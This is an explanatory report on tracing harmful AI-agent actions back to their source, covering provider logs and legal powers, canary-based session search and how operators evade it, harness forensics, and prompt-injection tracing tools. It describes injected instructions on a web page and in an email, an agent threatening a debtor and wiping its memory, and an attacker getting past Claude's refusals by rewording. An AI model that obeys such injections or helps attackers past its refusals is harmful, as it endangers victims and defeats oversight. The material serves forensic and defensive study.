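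Keller can't simply ask a provider who sent the email. In the United States she could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order disclosure of the account holder's identity, but the Stored Communications Act generally prevents the companies it covers from giving the contents of messages to private parties. The police have stronger powers under the same act:

| US instrument | What the police need | What they can get |
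|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | A request to the provider, without a judge | Existing records kept for 90 days, and another 90 on renewal |
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation, usually without a judge | Name, address, login times, network addresses, means of payment |
| Court order | Specific facts that show the records are relevant | Further account and usage records |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, which a judge has to accept | Prompts and answers |

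Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 for email and remote computing, and how it applies to AI services isn't fully settled. Under its published policy, OpenAI asks for a warrant or an equivalent order before it discloses what a user wrote.

The preservation request is the most urgent of the four because it stops the provider from deleting records. It can save only records that still exist, and the provider needs to know which ones to save. This is easy if the police know the account. In Keller's case they have only a text, so the provider would first have to search its logs for it. The next section covers the problems with such a search.

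In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US warrant for ChatGPT prompts, obtained by Department of Homeland Security investigators who were looking for the administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts and answers, including one about a meeting between Sherlock Holmes and a Star Trek character. The warrant described the account by these exchanges and required OpenAI to provide the user's details. The case shows that a court will issue such a warrant, but it doesn't show that prompts alone can lead to an unknown person, because the investigators had already identified their suspect from what he had said about himself.

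Such demands were still rare in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI reported receiving 71 government requests for user data and disclosing information about 132 accounts. These figures are now old, and they don't show how many cases involved agents. They also can't show how often the police gave up because they didn't know which company to ask.

If Keller lives in the EU and the provider is American, her police may need help from US authorities. This traditional route often takes months, far longer than providers keep ordinary logs, so a quick preservation request matters even more. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 removed one obstacle by requiring US companies to produce data they control, wherever they store it. It also allows foreign authorities to send orders directly to US companies if their country has an agreement with the US, as Britain and Australia do.

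Since August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has also allowed EU authorities to order a service provider's representative in the EU to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. They can generally order content only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, but they can order data that only identifies a subscriber for any offence. Lawmakers had communication and storage services in mind, and a company that answers prompts and deletes them after a month may argue that it offers neither.

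### When the law requires logs

None of these powers obliges a provider to create a record, but the EU AI Act requires records for some systems. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can monitor how the system works and trace situations in which it becomes dangerous. Under Article 19, the company that supplies such a system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system.

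The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the duties probably won't help Keller. An agent that collects unpaid invoices doesn't obviously fall into a high-risk category, and somebody who sets up an agent to threaten people is unlikely to keep its logs as required. A compliant log might also omit the text she needs, because the act requires a record of relevant events, not a full copy of every prompt and answer. The duties are more useful when an honest organisation causes harm by accident. If a company's recruitment agent leaked an applicant's medical history, for instance, both the supplier and the company would still have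 records five months later.

### The privacy dispute

Requiring providers to keep all prompts and answers for longer would make more cases traceable. It would also preserve the conversations of hundreds of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, many of whom tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A court weighed a similar conflict in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The newspaper and other publishers argued that the deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI replied that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case.

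The preservation order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or to customers with zero retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025. The court then ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026, finding that the sample was relevant and that removing those details, together with a confidentiality order, sufficiently protected users.

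Opponents of retention see the case as confirmation that if conversations are stored, someone will demand access in ways users never expected. Someone who deleted a chat about a divorce had no reason to think it would be kept because of a copyright suit. Supporters reply that a court can control who reads stored data. The publishers received a sample of chats without names rather than a searchable archive of everyone's chats.

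That reply is less convincing when the purpose is attribution, because the police need the identifying details that OpenAI had to remove for the publishers. A narrower search would have to protect users' privacy instead. A provider could look for the wording of Keller's email, report the one account in which it appears and disclose nothing about the others. To make that search possible, it would still have to keep everyone's text until somebody asked.

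Keeping conversations for a fixed, fairly short period, combined with fast preservation, seems a better compromise than storing them for years. This would not help victims who discover the harm late, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Extending the period from 30 days to six months would cover many of those victims, but if use stayed constant, a court, a dishonest employee or a thief could obtain about six times as many conversations at any moment.

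## How can an observed act be matched to one session among millions?

If the police have the text of the threat to Maria Keller but no account name, a provider can search its stored answers for one unusual sentence from it. The search should find the session and the account, as long as the log still exists and the agent sent the text unchanged.

### Searching the stored answers

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that can find text even after somebody has rewritten it. The software compares the questioned text with every stored answer and reports a hit if the closest match is similar enough. Comparing words with BM25, an established search-engine formula that gives rare words more weight, was more accurate than comparing meanings by converting each text into a list of numbers.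 The researchers designed the search to recognise AI-generated text, but it would also lead to a customer if each answer were stored with an account number.

One study tested a search on two databases of 15 million generated passages each, using a second model to paraphrase 2,000 of the passages. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, the search caught 97.3% of the paraphrases in the database of book-like text and 80.4% in the one modelled on Wikipedia. Accuracy falls as a database grows. The search had caught 90.0% with only a million Wikipedia-like passages, and a provider that answers millions of requests a day would pass 15 million within days. The search also found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens and did well only from about 50 tokens, so a three-line threat may be too short to trace once somebody has reworded it.

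These figures probably overstate how well the method would find an account. The test counted a paraphrase as caught if any stored passage was similar enough, even if the paraphrase came from a different one. An investigator needs the original passage, because a similar one may belong to another customer.

A warrant that Homeland Security investigators obtained in 2025 for ChatGPT prompts shows the method at its easiest. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that it covered only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy answers. According to heise online's *Precedent*, one answer was a poem about the song Y.M.C.A. in the style of Donald Trump. Hardly anyone else could have received both answers, so a false match was very unlikely. OpenAI apparently complied and sent a spreadsheet, but it hasn't explained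 how it can search for a prompt without an account name, or how far back it can search.

An operator can defeat the search by rewriting the model's output on his own computer before the agent sends it. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a later test in which five successive paraphrases cut the accuracy of this kind of search by 75%. It is unclear whether the search missed texts that kept their meaning or the paraphrasing had changed the meaning. *SEFD* (2024) partly remedies this by adding each recognised paraphrase to the database, so that the next paraphrase has a closer match. This helps only if the intermediate versions reach the database, and an operator who rewrites in private would send out only the last one.

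A hit can also lead to the wrong person. If Keller pasted the email into a chatbot to ask for advice and the answer quoted it, the search would find her account. The investigator should check which session first produced the text and what its user had asked for.

### Planting something to search for

The operator controls what leaves the agent, but the people it deals with control part of what goes in. Chocron and colleagues, who published their canary protocol in May 2026 and have since revised it, use this second channel. Keller, as the victim, reports the threat to an authority, which could be the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority needs a secure working relationship with the provider, but no help from the operator or the agent. The protocol has four steps:

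1. The authority places a canary in something the agent will read. In this case it could send a reply from Keller's mailbox with an invented case number.
2. It records when the agent read the reply, then sends the canary to each participating provider with a narrow time window around that moment.
3. Each provider searches the inputs of all sessions active in the window and ranks the ones that match.
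4. The provider warns or suspends the account itself, or passes the candidates to the authority for further investigation.

The authority doesn't have to know which model the agent uses, because it can ask every provider. Each provider searches its own sessions, so the authority doesn't see the ones that don't match.

A canary can be sent directly to an agent that accepts messages, such as a chatbot, a phone agent or an agent with a mailbox. Chocron and colleagues centre the window on the time of the message. This could fail with email, because an agent that checks its mailbox once an hour may read the canary 55 minutes after it arrives. The window would have to cover the whole hour and would include many more innocent sessions.

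If the agent contacts others but can't be contacted, the authority has to place the canary where it expects the agent to go next. An agent's path is predictable if it works through a company's staff list or scans servers in numerical order. Other agents are less predictable and only favour a certain kind of victim. The authority adds a trigger, such as an alert when somebody opens a file, to learn when the agent has read the canary. If the authority guesses the path wrong, it loses time but doesn't incriminate anyone, because nobody reads the canary.

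A canary, or planted string, is riskier on a public page because other people's chatbots may read it too. Bystanders filled the pages of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, with such strings. A provider searching for them would also have found everyone who had asked a chatbot to read those pages, probably including Shambaugh.

### Exact strings

A lexical canary is a particular sequence of characters, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a customer's message. If the last six characters are random letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, so two people are unlikely to produce the same code by chance. When nobody filtered the agent's input, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had placed in a conversation and every random identifier in a server's response.

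The authority may not need to plant anything, since it can search for any long enough passage that only this agent read during the window. Hugging Face might have used this method in July 2026, after an intruder had taken credentials from its production systems that other people's agents had no reason to read. If Hugging Face could have asked every provider to search for one of those credentials, OpenAI might have found the responsible sessions sooner than it did through its own investigation. OpenAI later searched its own transcripts in a similar way, looking for the location of the agents' message board.

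Ordinary processing can destroy an exact string even if the operator has nothing to hide. Speech recognition may transcribe a code wrongly, and a harness may summarise old messages to save space. It therefore helps to put the code where the agent needs it. In a test with attacks on websites, Chocron and colleagues placed a second model between the server and the agent to strip out tracking data. Identifiers in filenames got through in 90% of cases and those in HTML meta tags, which carry information about a page, in 24%. A filter that looked for canaries still let through 77% of the identifiers in filenames. The filters also reduced the share of tasks the agent solved, from 46% without a filter to 27% with the general one and 9% with the one that looked for canaries.

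Despite that damage, a determined operator can still remove exact strings by having a model reword everything before the agent's main model reads it. This works even if he doesn't know the strings are there.

### At least m of k secret properties

A semantic canary is a feature of the content that should survive rewording, such as a caller's anger, the subject of a message or the layout of a page. A classifier looks for these features in the text of a session or in the model's internal activity as it processes that text. One feature can't identify a session, because many sessions share it; many callers are angry, for example. The authority therefore draws k features at random from a list of n and works them all into what the agent reads. The provider counts a session as a match if it finds at least m of the k.

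The protocol assumes that the operator knows the list, k and m, but not which features are drawn. Relying on a secret list would be risky, because the authority has to share it with providers and use it repeatedly. Each draw is new and secret, and there are 142,506 ways to draw five features from a list of 30.

A hypothetical example shows why this favours the provider. Suppose each of 30 features occurs independently in 10% of ordinary conversations, and a match requires at least three of a particular five. The provider knows which five to look for, and only about 0.9% of innocent conversations contain at least three of them. The operator doesn't know, so to be safe he has to discard every conversation with at least three of the 30 features, including 59% of the innocent ones. Real features tend to occur together, so the actual rates have to be measured, but the operator's test will always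 be broader than the provider's.

He could instead remove features from everything the agent reads. To be certain of escaping, he would have to remove 28 of the 30, though removing a fixed set of 15 would work half the time. Chocron and colleagues try to make removal hurt the agent's performance by choosing features it needs for its task. An agent that demands money from Keller has to know whether she is frightened, wants to negotiate or has threatened to call the police. If the operator's software replaces her fear with indifference, the agent will respond as if she were indifferent.

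The list also mustn't contain features that stand out. To build one, Chocron and colleagues had a language model propose features and estimated how often each occurred in 500 ordinary texts. They then dropped the very rare features, which would alert the operator, and the very common ones, which would give the provider little information.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested three kinds of agent. For conversational agents, Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations on everyday topics, with a list of 30 features. For web agents that collect pages, the researchers planted features in 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used about 200,000 other pages as innocent material. To test hacking, an agent built on Qwen 3.5-9B attacked 15 practice websites, each hiding a piece of text for it to find. The features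 planted in the web pages and the practice sites came from the same list of 28.

The next table gives the share of marked inputs the provider would recover when the authority plants five features. In generic rewriting, the operator's software rewords everything without having the list of features. In informed rewriting, it has the list and replaces every listed feature it finds with a different one.

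| Setting | Needed for a match | No evasion | Generic rewriting | Informed rewriting | Innocent inputs that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Generic rewriting defeats searches for exact strings, but it did little harm here. Informed rewriting nearly defeated the search in conversations, the setting closest to Keller's. A web page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, so the rewriting software tends to miss some of the signs. In the conversations, the researchers had put each feature in a single message, so one successful replacement could remove it.

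Planting more features makes a match more robust. With nine features and a threshold of two, the provider still recovered 92% of conversations after informed rewriting, compared with 47% at a threshold of four. However, the lower threshold also matches more innocent conversations.

A provider that wants few false matches has to set a higher threshold. The last column below gives the share of innocent inputs an operator would lose if he discarded, rather than rewrote, every input that might match.

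| Setting | Needed for a match | Recovered without evasion | Innocent inputs that match | Innocent inputs the operator discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 84.0% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 45.9% |
| Hacking | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.80% | 42.7% |

An operator will choose the form of evasion that does his scheme the least harm. Losing 84% of conversations would ruin a fraud that depends on reaching thousands of people, but informed rewriting may do much less damage. At the strict setting for conversations, informed rewriting would leave the provider with under 47%, since six features are harder to find than four.

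The evidence is weakest on how much informed rewriting harms the agent's work. In conversations with nine planted features, it removed 28% of names and 27% of numbers and made messages about twice as long. Nobody measured whether an agent would then be worse at deceiving people. In the hacking test, it reduced the share of solved tasks from 39% to 17% with six features and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five, the agent did better with rewriting than without, but only by one session out of 28. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they measured these effects at different settings from the recovery rates in the first table, so nobody knows how much the agent's work would suffer if an operator reduced recovery to 19.2%.

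The rewriting software also ran on small models. A better model would presumably keep more of the names and numbers while changing the tone. And some tasks need very little information. An operator could have a model on his own computer read Keller's replies and pass on only "she refuses" or "she has paid". This would remove almost every planted feature, and an agent trying to get 900 euros from her could probably still do so with that little information.

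### How many innocent people would be on the list?

Suppose a provider has 50,000 sessions active in the time window, one of which belongs to the agent that threatened Keller. At the strict setting for conversations, that session has a 79.0% chance of matching, and 0.20% of the other sessions, or about 100, also match. A matching session picked at random therefore has a less than 1% chance of being the right one.

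A list of 100 accounts is still useful, because an investigator can compare that many with payment records or login times, but not 50,000. Suspending all 100, or giving their names to the police as suspects, would be indefensible. The looser rule of three out of five would recover 96.4% of marked conversations, but it would also return about 750 innocent candidates. If the authority asks five providers of the same size under the strict rule, it gets about 500 candidates.

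A second message to the agent, with a new draw, could shorten the list of candidates. If false matches were independent, an average of only 0.2 of the 100 innocent candidates would match again, and the right session would match both times in about 62% of cases. False matches are probably not fully independent, because a long and varied session is more likely to match any draw. The authority could also put an exact code in the same message. If the operator doesn't filter the agent's input, the code will identify the session and the list of features won't be needed.

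### Limits of the tests and of the method

A single small model generated the innocent conversations in the test, which were ordinary, helpful exchanges. A real provider's logs contain legal drafts, hours-long programming sessions and conversations between agents. Nobody has measured how often the planted features occur together in such material, and the figure of 100 candidates depends entirely on that frequency.

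The false-match rate for hacking comes from 150 unmarked sessions, so each session changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also chose the classifier's sensitivity for hacking after comparing results for several options. At the sensitivity they used for web pages, the classifier would have recovered only 71.9% of marked hacking sessions under one of the rules they tried.

In the web and hacking tests, the marked inputs were longer than the innocent ones, and the researchers ran no comparison with inputs of equal length. The extra text may therefore account for part of the high recovery. The tests could also understate how often false matches occur, since a long innocent session has more places for a feature to occur than the short ones tested.

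Chocron and colleagues describe the search as practical at a provider's scale. They tested its speed on exact strings in up to 13,000 documents, and search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, which is encouraging. Searching for features takes more computation because a classifier has to process every active session, though providers already run similar classifiers for safety. The experiments used the researchers' own data rather than any provider's logs.

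All of this requires the agent to read something after the authority gets involved, unless it has already read a passage that can serve as a canary. If Keller's agent sends one email and never opens the mailbox again, it won't read anything she plants there. The same problem arises when an agent publishes a false accusation and stops. Output search is better in those cases because it needs only the text the agent has already sent or published. The two methods complement each other fairly well, because an operator who rewrites everything the agent sends out may leave what it reads unchanged.

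The search also works only if the provider that holds the session's records is among those the authority asks and agrees to take part. Missing logs, resellers and self-hosted models limit this search, as they limit any other use of provider records.

An operator could use a canary to implicate someone else by reading Keller's reply on his own machine and forwarding it to an innocent company's customer service agent. That agent would pass the canary to its provider within the time window, and the search would find the company. An investigator should find out how the canary entered a session before treating the session's account holder as a suspect.

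### Preventing abuse of the search

A tool that finds one session by its content can also find people by what they discuss. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies, limit the number of requests, keep records for audit and review each match before acting on it. They also want the threshold for a match to reflect the consequences of a mistake, since a police raid on the wrong home is far worse than a warning to the wrong customer.

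Even with these safeguards, the provider can't tell from the list of features, time window and threshold it receives whether the authority planted anything. The list for web pages includes religion, health and non-profit advocacy. An official could submit the same kind of request, with no crime behind it, to find out which customers' agents had been reading about religion and health that afternoon. A provider could make this harder by demanding proof that the authority had drawn the features at random and deposited a sealed copy of the draw with a court before contacting the agent.

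Such searches are somewhat suspect under US law, at least when they cover many people. In a piece for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026), Pfefferkorn argues that the warrant requirement for the contents of messages also covers prompts and answers. A warrant has to describe what the police may search for, and she thinks the one for ChatGPT prompts did this well because it was limited to a single user. She contrasts it with warrants for everyone who searched Google for a certain address, which might identify an arsonist but also his neighbours' party guests and a pizza courier.

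The nearest precedent is *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a US Supreme Court case about the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. The police had a warrant for Google's records of all phones within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. Google first supplied the records without names, the police narrowed the list, and Google then identified three users. The court decided that obtaining this location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It did not decide whether this warrant was reasonable and sent that question back to the lower court, as *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) explains.

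A search for an exact code resembles the ChatGPT warrant, because it should match one session. A search for features that returns 100 innocent customers is closer to the warrant for phones near the credit union. Speakers at a panel summarised in *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, expected courts to accept narrow demands for AI chats more readily than broad ones. The EFF, a digital rights group, wants AI companies to resist bulk searches of their users' chats. OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025) already requires a request to give a time period and identify the account unambiguously. An authority with a canary can give the period but can't identify the account, because that is what it is searching for.

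Withholding the candidates' names at first, as Google did, would protect them less than it seems. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to match anonymous conversations with users whose earlier conversations they had. They re-identified at least one conversation for about 50% to 75% of users in a collection of programming sessions and up to 10% in a collection of general chats. They accepted a high error rate, with 10% of unknown users wrongly matched to somebody. An authority would need earlier conversations to compare, but the provider has those for every regular customer. It would therefore be safer for the provider to narrow the list itself and disclose only the session numbers and match scores until a judge approves releasing more.

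## What do the agent's own files show about who gave the order?

A provider may have deleted the conversation by the time it finds the account behind the threat to Maria Keller. The operator's computer may still have a copy, because many harnesses save one to disk while the agent works. If the police seize Brandt's computer, they can look there for evidence of whether he ordered the threat, the agent came up with it, or an outsider gave the agent the idea.

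### What a harness leaves on disk

To find out what traces OpenClaw leaves, Gruber and Hilgert read its source code, installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and gave it a series of tasks. They copied the whole disk after each task and compared the copy with the previous one, which let them link each new, changed or deleted file to a task. Nearly all the traces, apart from the runtime logs, were in a hidden folder called .openclaw.

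| File or folder | Contents | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json and its backups | Model, chat channels and permissions, with some earlier versions | Working out which settings applied on the day |
| SOUL.md, USER.md, MEMORY.md, HEARTBEAT.md | The agent's character, facts about the user, memories, recurring tasks | Finding standing instructions |
| Session transcripts | Messages, the model's reasoning if the provider supplies it, tool calls and results | Following an action back to a request |
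| Schedules and their run histories | Tasks set to run later, with times and outcomes | Explaining actions that no fresh message preceded |
| Subagent register | Tasks the agent passed to temporary helpers | Connecting a helper's actions to the main agent |
| Credential files | Logins for chat services and model providers | Finding other companies that may have records |
| Runtime logs in /tmp/openclaw | Technical events, including the start and end of tool calls | Checking the transcript |

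The transcripts are the most useful of these files. Each tool call has an identifier that OpenClaw repeats in the result, so an investigator can match every command to its output. Telegram messages can include the time and the sender's name and account number, which helps if several people can write to the agent.

When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but renames it and adds the time of deletion. It deletes runtime logs after 24 hours and runs this clean-up when it starts, so an investigator who opens the program on a seized computer could destroy evidence. The logs are worth saving because a tool call that appears in them but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript.

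Some other harnesses keep similar records. *Lab Notes* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, explains that Claude Code's session logs contain the commands it ran, their output, the files it read or changed and any subagents it started. Investigators can read these logs without Anthropic's help. But Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier study that recovered no structured record of tool calls from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together.

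### From files to a finding

Gruber and Hilgert divide the examination into phases. Investigators first establish which model, instructions and permissions the agent had. They then reconstruct what information it had at the time, who communicated with it and what it did, before trying to explain its actions. This sequence is sensible because an investigator who starts with a theory about Brandt will easily find a sentence in a long transcript to support it.

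The communication phase includes working out what the operator could see. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer to the user and leaves the reasoning and tool calls in the transcript. Brandt might therefore have seen the message "Reminder sent to Ms Keller" but not the reminder itself.

In the last phase, investigators put each action into one of four classes:

- Instructed: the user asked for it directly, for example by telling the agent to threaten Keller.
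- Interpreted: the agent derived it from an ambiguous request, such as to be firm with her.
- Self-initiated: the agent decided on it without a request that covered it.
- Indeterminate: the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Some records are misleading about who gave the order. When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the task as a message from the user, although the main agent wrote it. A scheduled task can look as if the agent initiated it because no message precedes the action, but Brandt may have ordered it three weeks earlier. The investigator has to find out who created the schedule.

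The instructions in force at the time can also be hard to recover. OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the full text the model received at each step. The transcript includes changes the agent made to SOUL.md with its own tools, but not changes Brandt made in a text editor. In long sessions, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. If Brandt wrote "never threaten anyone" on Monday and the summary left it out on Tuesday, the agent's threat would be partly the result of a software failure, which none of the four classes describes.

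Repeating the experiment may not settle such doubts. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes a line in HEARTBEAT.md, even when they held constant everything they controlled. The model's choices and the traces they left varied between runs, although the configuration files and folder layout stayed the same.

The study also covered only one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the program was changing fast. Gruber and Hilgert left out the computer's working memory and network traffic, and didn't test how long the traces last. They compared their categories of evidence with published studies of AutoGen and the ChatGPT mobile app, but didn't examine either program themselves. Their list is a good guide to where to look, but an investigator should check it against the version of OpenClaw on the seized machine.

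### The attacker who left his résumé

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the malware researchers at OALABS, describes a case in which an attacker left such files on someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion and downloaded the attacker's working folder before cleaning up. The folder contained Claude Code and Codex installations with records of more than 1,000 sessions, according to OALABS. The researchers had Claude write a program to help them sort through the sessions. The sessions and other files in the folder documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

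The transcripts left little doubt that the human attacker had ordered the attacks. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes vague prompts such as "recon this", after which Claude looked for exposed services, wrote attack code and collected data. In Gruber and Hilgert's classification, the attacks were instructed, and many of the individual steps were interpreted. The attacker told the agents that he was conducting authorised security tests. Across all sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, and he usually got around them by rewording the request. The agents also estimated what the stolen data might be worth, but the logs don't show that he made any money.

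His victims might have thought they were facing someone much more skilled. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) warns that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. In this case the prompts showed how little of the skill was his, and the victims' own servers could not have contained that information.

The files could also have incriminated an innocent person. The attacker was using a copy of a software developer's Claude Code installation. OALABS put the sessions in chronological order and found months of work on websites and other harmless projects. The developer's server was under attack by 2 February 2026, and on 16 February the attacker copied the whole Claude installation to a server he controlled. Both people's sessions were in the same folders, so an investigator who assumed a single user would have blamed the developer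 for the attacker's sessions. If the attacker also kept the developer's login, Anthropic's account records would have pointed to the developer too.

The file dates revealed the theft, because the installation had been in use for months before it reached the hacked server. The attacker's folder contained other stolen Claude installations in compressed archives, so he probably stole them routinely.

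He then asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address to the agent. From this and other evidence, the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

That belief is well supported, but it is not a court finding. A résumé alone would be weak evidence, because people edit résumés for friends, and one found in a stolen installation might belong to the previous owner. Investigators have to show that the résumé session took place after the theft and that the same person ran the attacks. The IP address helps because it is separate evidence that an internet company can check.

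Other attackers make similar mistakes. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that the security company Cisco has collected a significant corpus of prompt logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. But such a collection contains logs only from attackers who left them where others could find them, so it is weak evidence about more careful attackers.

One machine may contain several people's commands for reasons other than theft. SecuriTricks' *Untangling a Linux Incident With an OpenAI Twist* (2026) summarises a case in which a computer's legitimate user had Codex investigate suspicious activity while the intruders were still active. Codex's commands resembled an attacker's and set off security alerts. In such a case, the agent's transcript can help clear the user, because investigators can rule out the commands it contains and focus on the rest.

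### Working through a transcript

Suppose the police find the following entries in Brandt's OpenClaw transcript for 3 March. The entries are invented.

| Line | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | A Telegram message from Brandt's account asks the agent to collect his unpaid invoices and be firm |
| 2 | 09:03 | The agent reads the invoice list, which includes 900 euros from Keller |
| 3 | 09:08 | The agent opens a web page about Keller's shop; a comment there describes her divorce and tells AI assistants to threaten debtors with exposure |
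| 4 | 09:13 | A summary of the model's reasoning mentions that a reminder with consequences is more likely to work |
| 5 | 09:14 | The agent emails the threat to Keller |

The investigator works backwards from line 5, looking for the first entry that contains the idea of a threat. Line 4 mentions consequences but not where the idea came from. Line 3 contains both the private information and an instruction to use it, while Brandt asked only for firmness. Prompt injection is therefore the leading explanation. It does not clearly fit any of the four classes, because the order came from neither the user nor the agent.

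Small changes to these facts would lead to a different finding. If the comment had described the divorce without addressing AI assistants, the threat would be the agent's interpretation of "be firm". If Brandt had asked only for a list of unpaid invoices, the agent would have contacted Keller on its own initiative. If the Telegram account number in line 1 belonged to a stranger, or the session had taken place before the files reached this computer, the police would have to consider whether the installation had been hijacked or stolen.

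Before accepting the injection explanation, they should read the standing instructions, since Brandt could have put an order to threaten debtors in SOUL.md. They can also rerun the agent from line 3 with the recorded web page, and again with the comment removed. If the agent threatens Keller in 17 of 20 runs with the comment and 1 of 20 without it, the comment made a large difference. If the counts are 17 and 16, the comment made almost no difference, and the cause is more likely Brandt's instructions or the model itself. The comparison requires many runs because the agent may behave differently each time, and it is possible only if the same model version is still available.

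Even a clear result doesn't identify who wrote the comment. The website's records might lead to a competitor of Keller's, or to Brandt, who could have planted it to give himself an excuse.

### Finding the source automatically

Real logs can run to thousands of entries, so researchers are trying to automate this backward search. *PromptLocate* (2025) looks for the injected text itself. In one test, attackers hid instructions in product reviews so that a model summarising them would complain of poor quality. A platform that finds the contaminated reviews knows which users to investigate.

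*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs the actions that followed from the injection. In its example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. A hidden instruction on the download page leads the agent to register an attacker's access key, read the user's email, check the GitHub account and clear its own memory. The agent continues the user's task between these actions, and someone later notices only that its memory is empty.

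AgentTracer starts from that last action and goes back to the nearest user request. It uses the model's reasoning records to link each action to the material that led the agent to take it. It then checks whether the request covers the action, its target and any conditions, using a database of the supporting steps that a task normally needs. The actions outside the request form a chain, which AgentTracer follows back to the page that contained the hidden instruction.

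The researchers tested it on logs of successful injections mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, it found the tool call through which the injection entered, and 93.56% of the actions it assigned to the attack were part of the attack. But the researchers assumed that nobody had altered the logs. Because the search stops at the nearest request, it may also have trouble with an instruction that entered the agent's memory days earlier.

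*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores how much each part of the history contributed to an agent's action. In one of its cases, a user asks an agent to read the latest email about a project, and the email contains a sentence telling the agent to ignore its instructions and send address data to an outsider. The method gave that sentence the highest score, above the user's request.

An action can have several sources, which a single score can hide. In Keller's email, the amount came from the invoice list, the tone perhaps from Brandt and the threat from a web page. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026), the investigator therefore asks about one aspect at a time, such as which rule allowed an action or where a number in it came from. The software returns the entry where that aspect originated and the later entries that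 carried it forward.

The method doesn't need access to the model that acted. Three small open-weight models read the transcript and compare the actual action with an alternative that lacks the feature in question. For Keller's email, the alternative might be a reminder without a threat. The software measures how sensitive the choice between the two is to each part of the history, and gives more weight to parts that are relevant to the question. If all three models identify the same source as the most likely, the software accepts it. Otherwise, another language model chooses from their top candidates.

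Liu and colleagues built A³Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 questions, from simulated agent sessions. The questions cover the rules behind an action, the origin of details, the spread of errors and the source of unsafe behaviour. The system identified the correct source for 64.5% of the 1,041 questions kept out of its tuning, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general-purpose models that read the whole transcript. Each recovered all the intermediate steps exactly for only about 30% of the questions.

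The better system still named the wrong source in more than a third of cases, so its answers are useful for deciding where to look first but not for accusing anyone. AgentTracer's higher score of 94% came from an easier task, in which it started from an action already known to be suspicious and looked for an outside instruction. Liu and colleagues' system was right 39.4% of the time on another benchmark for identifying the source of a risk.

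The method also ranks sources more accurately when the investigator's question names a specific detail of the action. Liu and colleagues scored each ranking 1 if the true source came first, ½ if it came second, and so on. The average was 0.515 for questions that named the detail and 0.228 for questions that didn't. An investigator should therefore ask where the threat came from, not just why the agent sent the email. Liu and colleagues add that their method traces evidence in the visible record, and doesn't show what happened inside the model or assign responsibility to a person.

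Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the model's stated reasoning. AgentTracer relies on it to connect one action with the next. But Gruber and Hilgert found that some providers release only summaries, and the stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced the model. Sardianos and colleagues would keep these explanations in the record but never treat them as evidence of a cause. That rule is safer when the finding is against a person, though the reasoning can still suggest which entries to remove in a rerun.

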